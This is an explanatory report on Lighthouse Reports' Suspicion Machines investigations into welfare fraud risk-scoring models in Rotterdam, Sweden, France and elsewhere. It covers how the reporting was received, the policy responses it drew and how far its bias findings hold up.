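# Reception, criticism and policy influence of Lighthouse Reports' Suspicion Machines

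## What did Suspicion Machines report, and how did other journalists receive it?

Suspicion Machines is a series of investigative reports about algorithms that European welfare agencies use to choose which benefit recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, published the first instalments in March 2023 with the American magazine WIRED and several Dutch outlets. The series went on to cover the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. Its main subject is a risk-scoring model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021, which scored each benefit recipient on how likely their case was to contain an error or fraud. The city stopped using it more than a year before the series appeared, after its own Court of Audit criticised the model.

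### How the Rotterdam model worked

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and checks only some of them each year. It chose some of the people it checked at random and others by theme (all men in one postcode, for example). From 2017 it also used a model built by the consulting firm Accenture. City staff took over the model in 2018.

The model learned from the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* notes that the label "fraud" in these records covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and some 20 measures of language. Another 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of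 the main WIRED article, reports that the model handled some of these crudely. It coded any remark in the general comment field as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise and complaint had the same effect on the score.

The model is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. In each tree, a person's record goes through up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question, until the record reaches an end point that carries a value. During training, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier trees. The program adds up the values from all the trees and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, the same characteristic can raise one person's score and lower another's.

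Officials ranked all recipients by score and treated the top tenth as high risk. Each year they flagged the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average, and investigated them. Being flagged did not in itself stop anyone's payments. Some people had to show bank statements or proof of address. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigators went into other people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and some people lost their benefits.

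The mayor and aldermen describe the procedure more mildly in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023). They call it a periodic interview that mostly serves to correct mistakes, and say that no algorithm ever selected cases for actual fraud investigations. The WIRED article describes a mother who complained about a home raid. An official review upheld her complaint, but the article does not say whether the model had picked her.

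### The Court of Audit report of 2021

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which examines the city's spending and policy, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") on 15 April 2021. The report found that the city had no complete overview of its algorithms and that nobody had final responsibility for them. For the welfare model, it found that the city had not recorded how it settled ethical questions, that recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to an interview, and that an input such as low literacy could serve as a proxy for a characteristic the model was not supposed to use. The city's executive accepted all six of the Court's recommendations.

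Dutch newspapers and broadcasters, including de Volkskrant, NRC and NOS, covered the report. Four days after it came out, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. The matter also reached the national parliament. The answers in Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops (2021), *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*, dated 3 June, relay the city's defence that an internal audit had found that the developers had thought carefully about bias, and that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. The claim about inputs was true of nationality, but gender was among them.

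According to Lighthouse Reports, the city decided in mid-2021 to stop using the model; the WIRED article dates the decision to late 2021. WIRED attributes it to outside criticism, while Lighthouse cites the city's statement that internal tests had found bias it could not remove. Neither reason involves the later series.

### What Lighthouse obtained and what it found

The Court had warned that outcomes might be biased, and Lighthouse needed the model to measure any bias. Over two years it sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands that a public body release documents or data, to authorities in a dozen countries. Rotterdam's model was not unusual, but the city became the main case because it was the only one of dozens willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*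 (2023).

Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance evaluations. Lighthouse and Argos, an investigative programme of the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, used these to carry out a partial audit, presented in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city later handed over the trained model file when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file that generated the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake and asked for the data to be deleted. Lighthouse decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication.

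With model and data in hand, the reporters compared selection rates, the share of each group that the model flags. They did this in two ways. The first was a plain comparison, which two groups pass if

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man).

The second asked whether the characteristic itself made the difference. For this the reporters made two copies of the dataset, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, left the remaining inputs *C* alone and scored both copies. The condition is then

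P(flagged | woman, *C* = *c*) = P(flagged | man, *C* = *c*).

Age had the strongest effect. Changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest. The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

Lighthouse Reports also found that people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch when it set all the language inputs to one or the other. The model had no field for ethnicity or place of birth. Lighthouse Reports treats language as the best available proxy for them, and on that basis says the model discriminated by ethnicity.

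The figures for gender and parenthood are harder to interpret. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. In a synthetic dataset that the reporters generated as a cross-check, men were slightly more likely to be flagged, and women fared worse only when everything else was equal. Parents crossed the high-risk threshold almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. But giving everyone one child and changing nothing else produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from circumstances that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a long relationship.

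WIRED used the example of an average 30-year-old man to show how small effects add up in a ranking. He ranks 16,815 out of 30,000, and people above 27,000 are at risk of investigation. Changing the person's sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. Together, these changes put the person above 27,000.

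Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, looked at the performance curve and called the model "essentially random guessing", a harsher assessment than the city's. Lighthouse could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others because the city withheld the labels showing who had broken the rules. Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said its own tests had also indicated bias.

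### Who published it

WIRED ran four articles in March 2023: one on the model, one on people it had flagged, one on Denmark and one on the companies that sell such systems. The Rotterdam magazine Vers Beton helped trace flagged residents and reported on young single mothers. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, examined the model's design choices. Lighthouse also lists Argos as a partner, with an item that has the same title as an article from 18 December 2021. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, cited that article in written questions the same year, so part of the reporting was older than the series.

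The other countries followed over the next twenty months:

- Denmark, March 2023, with WIRED: the data-mining unit of the national benefits authority and its fraud scores.
- Serbia, March 2023, with WIRED: a part of the article on the fraud-detection business, reported from Belgrade.
- Spain, April 2023, with El Confidencial: a social security system for checking people on sick leave.
- France, December 2023, with Le Monde: the model of CNAF, the national fund that runs family and housing benefits.
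- Sweden, November 2024, with Svenska Dagbladet: the model of the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan).

### How other journalists took it up

In the United States, Feathers used the series to show how hard it is to learn anything about government algorithms. His column for the technology newsroom The Markup, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, called the investigation "tremendous" and stressed the luck involved, as the training data had arrived by accident. For comparison, he described MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically refused unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of qualified people. Ten years after its launch, their lawyers still did not fully know how it worked. Feathers wrote that agencies regularly refuse his own requests by citing trade secrets. Staff of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit,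 told him that many agencies never answered their requests about Fraudcaster, a similar commercial system. Some others released their contracts but resisted sharing validation test results, which they called proprietary or confidential.

The Dutch response was quieter. In June 2023, *Undertones*, a newsletter from the citizen-media network Global Voices, asked the data scientist Leon Ingelse how people in the Netherlands were discussing such algorithms. He found that debate took place mostly in comment sections. He thought the case contradicted a common Dutch belief that the country has no structural racism. He suspected that the public was tired of the subject after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and was now more interested in ChatGPT. A simpler possible explanation is that Dutch newspapers had already covered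 the Rotterdam model two years earlier.

Hostile coverage is harder to find. According to Global Voices, conservative outlets such as the magazine EW argue that an algorithm that catches cheats works as it should, even if it is biased. But the EW example concerns visa applications, another dates from 2019, and neither disputes Lighthouse's findings in Rotterdam. The academics Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes make a more pointed complaint about the coverage in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025). They object that many journalists and scholars treated the case as a new problem of the data age, when Dutch welfare offices had long singled out migrant mothers for suspicion.

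Several retellings got basic facts wrong. Feathers wrote that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but Rotterdam's model chose people for checks, and his description fits Michigan better. Van Schie and colleagues write in their abstract that the city dropped the model in 2023 because of Lighthouse, although a table in the same chapter lists it as in use from 2018 to 2021. Rotterdam stopped work on a replacement in 2023. The WIRED article itself attributes the 2021 audit to the national Court of Audit instead of the city's. In a later investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports wrote that Rotterdam never ran its code for detecting bias, but left out the city's statement to WIRED that it had run similar tests and found some groups overrepresented.

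Lighthouse Reports published its scripts, workshop material and an interactive reconstruction of the model online. A developer's page, *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, explains the scoring program and refers readers to the Lighthouse methodology. Most of the other recorded reuse is by Lighthouse itself, in the later country reports and in Amsterdam.

### Awards

Four juries honoured the series, chiefly for how the reporters obtained and examined the models. Juries for such prizes do not test findings, and none of the announcements mentions a check of the results.

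The first award was the 2023 Philip Meyer Journalism Award, which recognises the use of social science methods in reporting. IRE (2024), the American association of investigative reporters that runs it, announced on 17 January 2024 that "Inside the Suspicion Machine" had won third place, behind entries from The Markup and Bloomberg News. The judges remarked on how rarely news organisations get hold of the kind of code the investigation had obtained.

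On 22 March 2024 the Sigma Awards (2024), an international data journalism competition, named the project one of ten winners from 591 entries. The competition's published comment repeats the Meyer judges' comment almost word for word, so the two hardly count as separate assessments.

IJ4EU (2024), a fund for cross-border reporting in Europe, gave the series an honourable mention at its Impact Awards on 26 September 2024. Three other investigations won. The jury praised the methodology for combining investigative reporting with technical analysis.

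A day later Access Info Europe (2024), which campaigns for the right to information, gave Lighthouse its first Access Info Impact Award for using freedom-of-information requests across six countries. Sweden was one of the six, though the Swedish report came out two months after the award.

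## What did governments and civil society groups do after publication?

The best-documented official response to the series was in Sweden, where the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry after reading Lighthouse's article. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency stopped using its model while the inquiry was open. Rotterdam paused work on a new model three months after the series began, and French campaign groups took CNAF to court, but there is much less evidence that the series led to either.

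### Sweden

The Swedish model scored parents who claimed temporary parental benefit, which covers days at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports (2024) first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021. Over the next three years, the agency rejected nearly all of several dozen freedom-of-information requests, and the reporters went to court twice. They eventually obtained a dataset that the Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises the agency, had used for a 2018 report. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017.

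On 27 November 2024, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model flagged women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education too often, and that people in these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely to come under suspicion. The official in charge of the model denied any wrongdoing.

Others had criticised the system before. A government committee warned in 2016 of extreme risks to personal integrity, the ISF concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, and the agency's data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020. The agency disputed the ISF's analysis and kept using the model, which dated from 2013.

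Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), a statement issued on the day of publication, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. Amnesty had reviewed the reporters' analysis and methodology and suggested changes, so it was not an outside observer. It conceded that it could not tell where the system fell under the EU AI Act, partly because the agency had disclosed so little, and based its demand on the right to equality and non-discrimination instead.

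Two months later, Isabell Mixter of the Left Party raised the matter in parliament. Her written question of 29 January, *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (Mixter, 2025), named Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet and asked whether the government would act on the repeated reports of flaws. Much of it matches the Swedish text of Amnesty's statement almost sentence for sentence, including the references to the ISF report and the data protection officer's warning, so the findings probably reached her at least partly through Amnesty.

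Anna Tenje, the minister responsible for social insurance, answered on 5 February. Her reply, Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), contains no new measure. She stressed that staff always check a flagged case by hand before deciding it, and that wrong payments cost the welfare systems an estimated 15 to 20 billion kronor a year. She then listed steps that were already in place or under way:

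- Parliament had amended the Social Insurance Code so that it expressly allowed the agency to use personal data in its checks.
- The government had told the agency to report on its use of AI by 2 June 2025, with an analysis of ethical and legal risks where relevant.
- An inquiry appointed in September 2024, before the Swedish findings came out, was to propose how Sweden should supervise compliance with the AI Act.

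She added that she assumed the agency was applying the law correctly.

IMY was the first authority to act. Its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the letter that opened its inquiry on 19 June, is the strongest evidence that the series led to official action. To explain why it was investigating, IMY wrote that it had, "among other things", read the article that Lighthouse published on 27 November 2024, which it attached as an annex. IMY may have had other reasons for the inquiry, but it named none.

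The authority asked the agency to describe any algorithm it used to select parents for checks, to explain whose data went into it and for what purpose, and to say whether the agency had carried out a data protection impact assessment. The authority set a deadline of 22 August and said it could issue a reprimand, order changes or, in some cases, impose a fine.

The agency's answer arrived on 5 September. It confirmed that the agency had used a machine-learning risk profile for this benefit, but said it had stopped using it just over a month earlier. That puts the withdrawal around the beginning of August, about six weeks after IMY's letter. The agency had no current plans to use the profile again for this benefit.

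IMY closed the case on 18 November, saying that the processing it had meant to examine had ended and there was no reason to investigate further (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). It therefore never ruled on whether the model had been lawful, and the data protection officer's 2020 objection remained unresolved. The inquiry covered only this one benefit.

The agency's reason for withdrawing the model is less certain. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* presents the decision as a consequence of the reporting and IMY's intervention. But a spokesperson told the magazine that the agency had stopped using the profile so it could assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act. The agency did not plan to bring it back because employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

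Both reasons could have applied without the series. They are also compatible with pressure from IMY, since an agency that has to explain its model to a regulator has good reason to check whether it is legal. The documents show that the article helped start the inquiry, but only the timing connects the inquiry to the withdrawal.

### The Netherlands

Rotterdam had last used its old model in 2021, but city staff worked on a successor. In July 2023 the newspaper AD reported that the Dutch data protection authority had "great concerns" about how the city looked for fraud. The city told AD that it had cancelled the successor in June.

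J.M. Nunnely, a city councillor for the liberal party D66, asked the mayor and aldermen whether the report was true. In its answer of 5 September 2023, Gemeente Rotterdam denied that it was working on a new version of the controversial algorithm and described development of the new model as "paused", a weaker term than AD had used. It referred the council to a letter of 27 June for details. The project team had included data scientists and privacy specialists and had held sessions on ethics, and no outside company took part.

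The September letter does not link the pause to the series. It mentions Lighthouse only once, where the city says it had been fully transparent about the old algorithm with the Court of Audit and Lighthouse, and would be equally open with the data protection authority. Councillor Nunnely did not mention the series either, and asked instead about the city's 2021 promise to do better, made in the same year as the Court of Audit report.

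It is also unclear whether the authority's concerns led to the pause. They became public after the city had decided to stop, although the authority may have approached the city earlier. The mayor and aldermen called that approach a request for information and declined to speculate about what had prompted it. The pause came three months after the series began. The attention the series drew may well have made a new model harder to defend, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

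### France: the case against CNAF

In France, a campaign against scoring benefit recipients was already under way when Lighthouse and Le Monde published their investigation in December 2023. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, had asked CNAF for its source code in 2022, and CNAF refused. In December 2022, the national commission on access to administrative documents found that the group was entitled to earlier versions of the code. In March 2023, CNAF handed over partial code for its 2010 and 2014 models. It withheld the code for the model then in use, developed in 2018.

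On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They included Amnesty International France, the disability association APF France handicap and a lawyers' union. Amnesty International demanded in *France* (2024) that the authorities stop using the model immediately. In July, the groups had asked CNAF's director to end the scoring. The lack of an answer counted as a refusal from 16 September, and the case formally challenged that refusal.

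La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* explains how the model works. Each year inspectors examine 10,500 randomly chosen files. CNAF uses the results to work out which characteristics go with an overpayment, which for the 2018 model meant at least 600 euros over six months. It tested 4,360 variables for that model and kept 41. The method is logistic regression, which is simpler than Rotterdam's decision trees:

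score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Each *x* is a characteristic of the household and each *b* is its weight. A characteristic raises the score if its odds ratio, e^*b*, is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. In the 2014 model, receiving the disability allowance while working had an odds ratio of 1.90, which would raise a household's score from 0.30 to about 0.45.

The groups argue that the scoring is unlawful for several reasons. They consider it disproportionate because CNAF processes data on 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, when it could find overpayments by other means. In 2021, the model triggered 69 percent of on-site checks, but these brought in only 49 percent of the money recovered from all on-site checks.

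They also rely on the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if what happens next depends decisively on it. CNAF replies that its score is not such a decision. The groups answer that the score determines which files appear on the inspectors' list. They have since cited minutes of CNAF's ethics committee from November 2025, which record that inspectors check almost all files in the top 1 percent.

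The remaining arguments concern discrimination and the lack of a clear legal basis. To argue indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the groups rely mainly on the sociologist Vincent Dubois. In a 2016 study based on CNAF data, he and two colleagues found that checks had become more concentrated on poorer recipients since the model was introduced. Single parents' share of on-site checks exceeded their share of all recipients by 16.4 percentage points in 2006 and by 29.2 points in 2014. The researchers attributed much of the overall shift toward poorer recipients to the model and some to checks on declared income.

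The argument about direct discrimination relies mainly on code that La Quadrature du Net had obtained itself. The group used the 2014 model to score several invented households and got scores from 0.083 to 0.574. It acknowledged that it had to make assumptions about the households.

The groups also cite Lighthouse and Le Monde here as confirmation. According to the journalists' modelling, a low-income parent who had divorced in the previous 18 months would score 0.66 on average, above an estimated threshold for checks of about 0.60. The groups also use a copy of CNAF's technical manual for the 2018 model hosted on DocumentCloud, a site where newsrooms often post their source material. They do not say who obtained it, so the journalists may have contributed more than the one explicit citation suggests. But the request for the code, the commission's opinion and the first release of code all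 came before the French investigation.

### France: the internal study and the new source code

In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department compared the highest-scoring 5 percent of recipients with all recipients in 2024, for both the 2018 model and its planned replacement. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, the highest-scoring group contained a disproportionate number of single parents (especially single mothers), unemployed people, low-income households and households where the recipient or their partner had a non-EU nationality. CNAF had shared the study with its ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants in the court case, and the claimants submitted it to the court in December 2025.

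La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes the study as an admission that the algorithm has discriminatory effects, but the results in the brief show only over-representation. Whether that is unlawful discrimination depends on whether CNAF can justify it, which is for the court to decide. CNAF disputes the study's reliability. The claimants reply that the model triggered checks on only about 1.9 percent of households in 2021, so the top 5 percent should include nearly everyone it selects. This inference is reasonable, but it does not establish the exact make-up of the smaller group. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsperson, also sent the court an opinion in October 2025, which according to La Quadrature du Net confirmed that the algorithm discriminates.

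CNAF published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026, the same month it began using the model. Five days later, it was still defending the secrecy of its code in court. The release covered only the new model, so La Quadrature du Net had to ask again for the 2018 version, which was in use when the case began.

The new code let outsiders see for the first time how CNAF weights its current variables. The model has two parts, one for months in which recipients declared their own income and one for months in which CNAF filled in the figures from employers' data. Having a child over 19 has an odds ratio of 1.5 in the first part and 2.1 in the second. Receiving more than 250 euros a month of the *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people in low-paid work, has odds ratios of 2.7 and 2.6. Earning twice the minimum wage has odds ratios of 0.5 and 0.4, which lowers a household's score. The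 claimants also asked the court to end the scoring from January 2026 if it found only the new model unlawful.

CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), a press pack from April, presents the release as a continuation of the fund's work on transparency with the ethics committee, and mentions neither the lawsuit nor the series. The committee first met in March 2025, five months after the groups went to court, so the case may have influenced both its creation and the release. CNAF also had a practical reason for the new model. In March 2025 it began to pre-fill the income declarations of 6.4 million recipients, which changed the data the model had to assess.

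Ten more organisations joined the case as interveners, bringing the total to 25 by January 2026. They included the trade union confederation CGT, the campaign network European Digital Rights and the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU. The written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

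In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a second case, which challenges the agreements under which police can ask for checks on benefit recipients. Unlike the first case, it concerns a practice that the group itself had revealed, in 2025.

### Denmark and Serbia

Amnesty International published a report on Denmark, *Coded Injustice*, on 13 November 2024, twenty months after Lighthouse and WIRED wrote about the country's benefits authority. In a brief summary two weeks later, Amnesty said the report describes how the authority's AI tools create mass surveillance and risk discrimination against people with disabilities, racialised groups, migrants and refugees. These concerns overlap with the subject of the series, but it is unclear from the summary how far Amnesty built on the journalists' work.

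In Serbia, Amnesty took part in a Constitutional Court challenge to the Social Welfare Registry, a system that partly automates decisions about benefits. La Quadrature du Net and its fellow claimants cite the challenge in their French application as proof of Amnesty's expertise, but they do not link it to the series.

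## How well do the findings stand up to criticism?

The finding that the models flag some groups far more often than others holds up well. The claims that these differences are unjustified, or that the models hardly work, are convincing only for some groups and some models. The agencies have rarely disputed Lighthouse's figures, and the argument is mostly about what they mean. Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias, and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency did not challenge how its data was analysed or the results. IMY closed its inquiry without ruling on the Swedish model, so official action did not settle whether Lighthouse was right.

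### Is a flag a disadvantage?

Anders Viseth, the Swedish agency's head of analytics, told the reporters that the agency does not consider selection a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, a spokesperson added that the system flags applications, not individuals, that a flag does not automatically lead to an investigation, and that people entitled to the benefit will receive it.

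That answers the charge that a program takes people's benefits away, but it does not address what happens between the flag and the decision. According to Computer Weekly, the cases with the highest scores go to a department that handles suspected crime. Its investigators can search social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes delayed payments and parents who could not afford essentials, and a correct decision at the end does not undo the delay. The agency also has a procedure for checking that its models treat groups equally. When asked why it had created one, it said only that this was "appropriate", but the procedure would serve little purpose if selection did no harm.

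Evidence from France is mixed on how much the human decision matters. *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the ethics committee minutes that the claimants cite against CNAF, also records that inspectors left 37 percent of files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for at least twelve months. That suggests inspectors use their own judgement, except in the top 1 percent, where they have little to decide because of the ranking.

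In its September 2023 letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam argued in its defence that an income consultant conducts the same interview with everyone selected, whether by the model or at random, and that fraud investigations start only from a tip or another concrete signal. The city is right that these are separate procedures, and Lighthouse often blurs them by writing of "fraud investigations". But the city itself called the project "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (welfare fraud analytics), as Rekenkamer Rotterdam noted in 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports, small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands for some of the people the model flagged.

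El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, their advice written for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. They accept that a re-examination is formally not a fraud investigation, but note that recipients find it stressful and may read the invitation as an accusation. Identical interviews also don't address the main complaint that some groups were much more likely to have to attend one.

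### Which measure of fairness counts?

The ISF based its 2018 criticism of the Swedish model on comparing each group's share of the errors found in random checks with its share of those found through the model. The agency replied that it was unclear whether the ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

It had a point, because there is no single accepted test. Academics have proposed dozens since 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals more often than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, rejected the measure that ProPublica had used. The selection rate shows only how often a model flags each group. Two further measures take account of whether its flags are correct:

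- False positive rate: the share of people without errors whom the model flags anyway.
- Precision: the share of flagged people whose cases do contain an error.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* applies these and other measures to 6,129 investigations from 2017. From about 977,730 applicants, the agency picked 1,047 of the cases at random and the model picked 5,082. The random cases show how common errors are in each group when the model doesn't select the cases. The table gives the ratio between the first group and the second.

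| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

For people with a foreign background, the measures point in opposite directions. The model flagged them much more often, including those who had made no mistake, but its flags were also more often correct for them than for people with a Swedish background. A formula links the measures:

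false positive rate = selection rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − error rate)

The error rate is the share of the whole group whose cases contain an error. If two groups have different error rates, no adjustment to the model can give them the same selection rate, precision and false positive rate, unless the model is never wrong.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 applicants, with errors in 30,000 cases in A and 20,000 in B. The model flags 1,000 people in A, 600 of them correctly, and 400 in B, 200 of them correctly. A's selection rate is then 2.5 times B's, and its precision is 1.2 times as high (60 percent against 50). The false positive rate is 0.57 percent in A (400 of the 70,000 applicants without errors) and 0.25 percent in B (200 of 80,000), so A's is 2.3 times as high. To bring A's false positive rate down to B's at the same precision, the agency could flag only about 440 people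 in A. It would presumably keep those with the highest scores, so A's precision would rise and the gap with B's would widen.

The example also shows why the Swedish false positive ratios add little to the selection ratios. Its false positive ratio of 2.3 is the selection ratio of 2.5 multiplied by 0.8 because precision differs and by 1.14 because error rates differ, and these two corrections partly cancel out. The Swedish model flagged only about 0.5 percent of applicants, so selection rates could differ by a factor of two or three, while the other terms differed much less. The false positive ratio for people with a foreign background was therefore 2.4, close to the selection ratio. Wrongful flags are a real burden, but the false positive ratio largely restates the selection ratio and should not count as separate evidence of bias. Applicants without errors, taken as a whole, also had less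 than about a half percent chance of being flagged.

The result for women is the strongest of the Swedish findings, and it does not depend on which measure is used. Random checks found no more errors among women than among men, yet the model flagged women over 1.5 times as often and was right about them slightly less often.

For the other groups, Lighthouse has a better argument than the false positive rate, because it also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of the errors in the random sample. All four disadvantaged groups were over-represented among those flagged, so higher error rates alone do not explain the difference. But flagging only the very highest scores tends to magnify real differences between groups. In the CNAF minutes, long-running overpayments occur in 31 percent of single parents' files and 18 percent of all files. Single parents account for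 27 percent of the long and large overpayments, but for 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores in the 2018 model and 49 percent of the top 1 percent. Some of the over-representation thus comes from checking so few people. It still needs a justification, and according to the minutes, it is up to CNAF to prove that its models do not discriminate.

The Swedish agency's own equal-treatment procedure is very lenient. It compares each group's share of the people flagged with its share of a random sample. A group fails if its share of the people flagged is double or half its share of the sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. For groups that fail, the agency compares their share of the people flagged with their share of the errors the model found, and allows a gap of up to 10 points. If a group fails again, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model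 anyway.

When Lighthouse Reports applied this procedure to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second. Men made up 44 percent of the random sample, so their share of the people flagged could drop to 22 percent before the procedure indicated a problem. At that point, the model would be flagging about 3.5 women for every man. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but refused to release any results.

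A later audit suggests that the agency has little basis for Viseth's assurance that it does not discriminate against anyone. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), by the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), examined seven agencies, including this one. It found that they knew little about the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions and rarely checked whether their countermeasures worked. The audit did not look for discrimination itself, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Lighthouse's findings.

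### What could the reporters not test?

In France, as in Rotterdam, Lighthouse had a model it could run but no data on whose cases contained errors. Lighthouse acknowledges that a model built to find errors should give higher scores to groups that make more of them. The ratio of 2.22 for poor Dutch therefore shows that Rotterdam's model treated language as a sign of risk, but not whether people with poor Dutch made more mistakes.

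But it is enough to refute what the city and its contractor had promised. Accenture advertised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and the alderman Richard Moti said there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

The Rotterdam tests had other weaknesses. Lighthouse ran them on the training data, where breaches were more than twice as common as in the city's random checks. The synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results, which makes it less likely that the main patterns came from the training data alone. Changing one characteristic at a time could also create unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The city retrained the model every year, but Lighthouse tested only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70 percent of the variables were the same as in the first version.

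In Sweden the reporters knew which cases contained errors but had neither the code nor the list of inputs, so they could not explain why the model flagged more women. They also could not examine combinations of traits, such as women with a foreign background. The data were seven years old at publication, so the patterns may have changed, but the agency refused to release anything newer.

Lighthouse also had to estimate the size of each group from the 1,047 random cases. For gender, the margin of error is about three percentage points, which puts the selection ratio of 1.5 between 1.3 and 1.7. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between women and men.

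### Did the models beat random selection?

Rotterdam's random checks found a breach in about 21 percent of cases, and the city rated its model 50 percent better than chance. If that refers to the share of checks that find a breach, the model reached about 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell went too far in calling it "essentially random guessing", although she was looking at a curve that covers every possible threshold, where the model did only slightly better than chance. Even on the city's figure, about two thirds of the people the model flagged had done nothing wrong. It is also unclear whether the model beat the city's older methods. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found in 2021 that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than those methods.

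The Swedish agency has better evidence for its claim that its models beat random selection. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018), by two of the agency's analysts, reports that cases picked by the risk profile contained errors clearly more often than randomly selected cases. Just over 30 percent of the random cases contained errors in 2017. Repayment and damages claims after suspected-crime investigations rose from about 7 million kronor in 2012 to almost 87 million in 2016. The paper attributes much of the overall growth in suspected fraud cases to the shift towards risk-based checks. This is the agency's account of its own work, but nothing in Lighthouse's analysis contradicts it, so Rotterdam's poor result does not carry over to Sweden.

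The agency's case is weaker when it equates errors with fraud. Arnek and Lovén wrote that they could not tell which errors were deliberate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency nevertheless counted an application in a random sample as fraud if two or more days were wrongly paid. Almost a quarter of the faulty applications met that definition, compared with just over 6 percent if the threshold had been four days. The agency estimates fraud in this benefit at 800 million kronor a year and uses the threat of fraud to justify the model and its secrecy.

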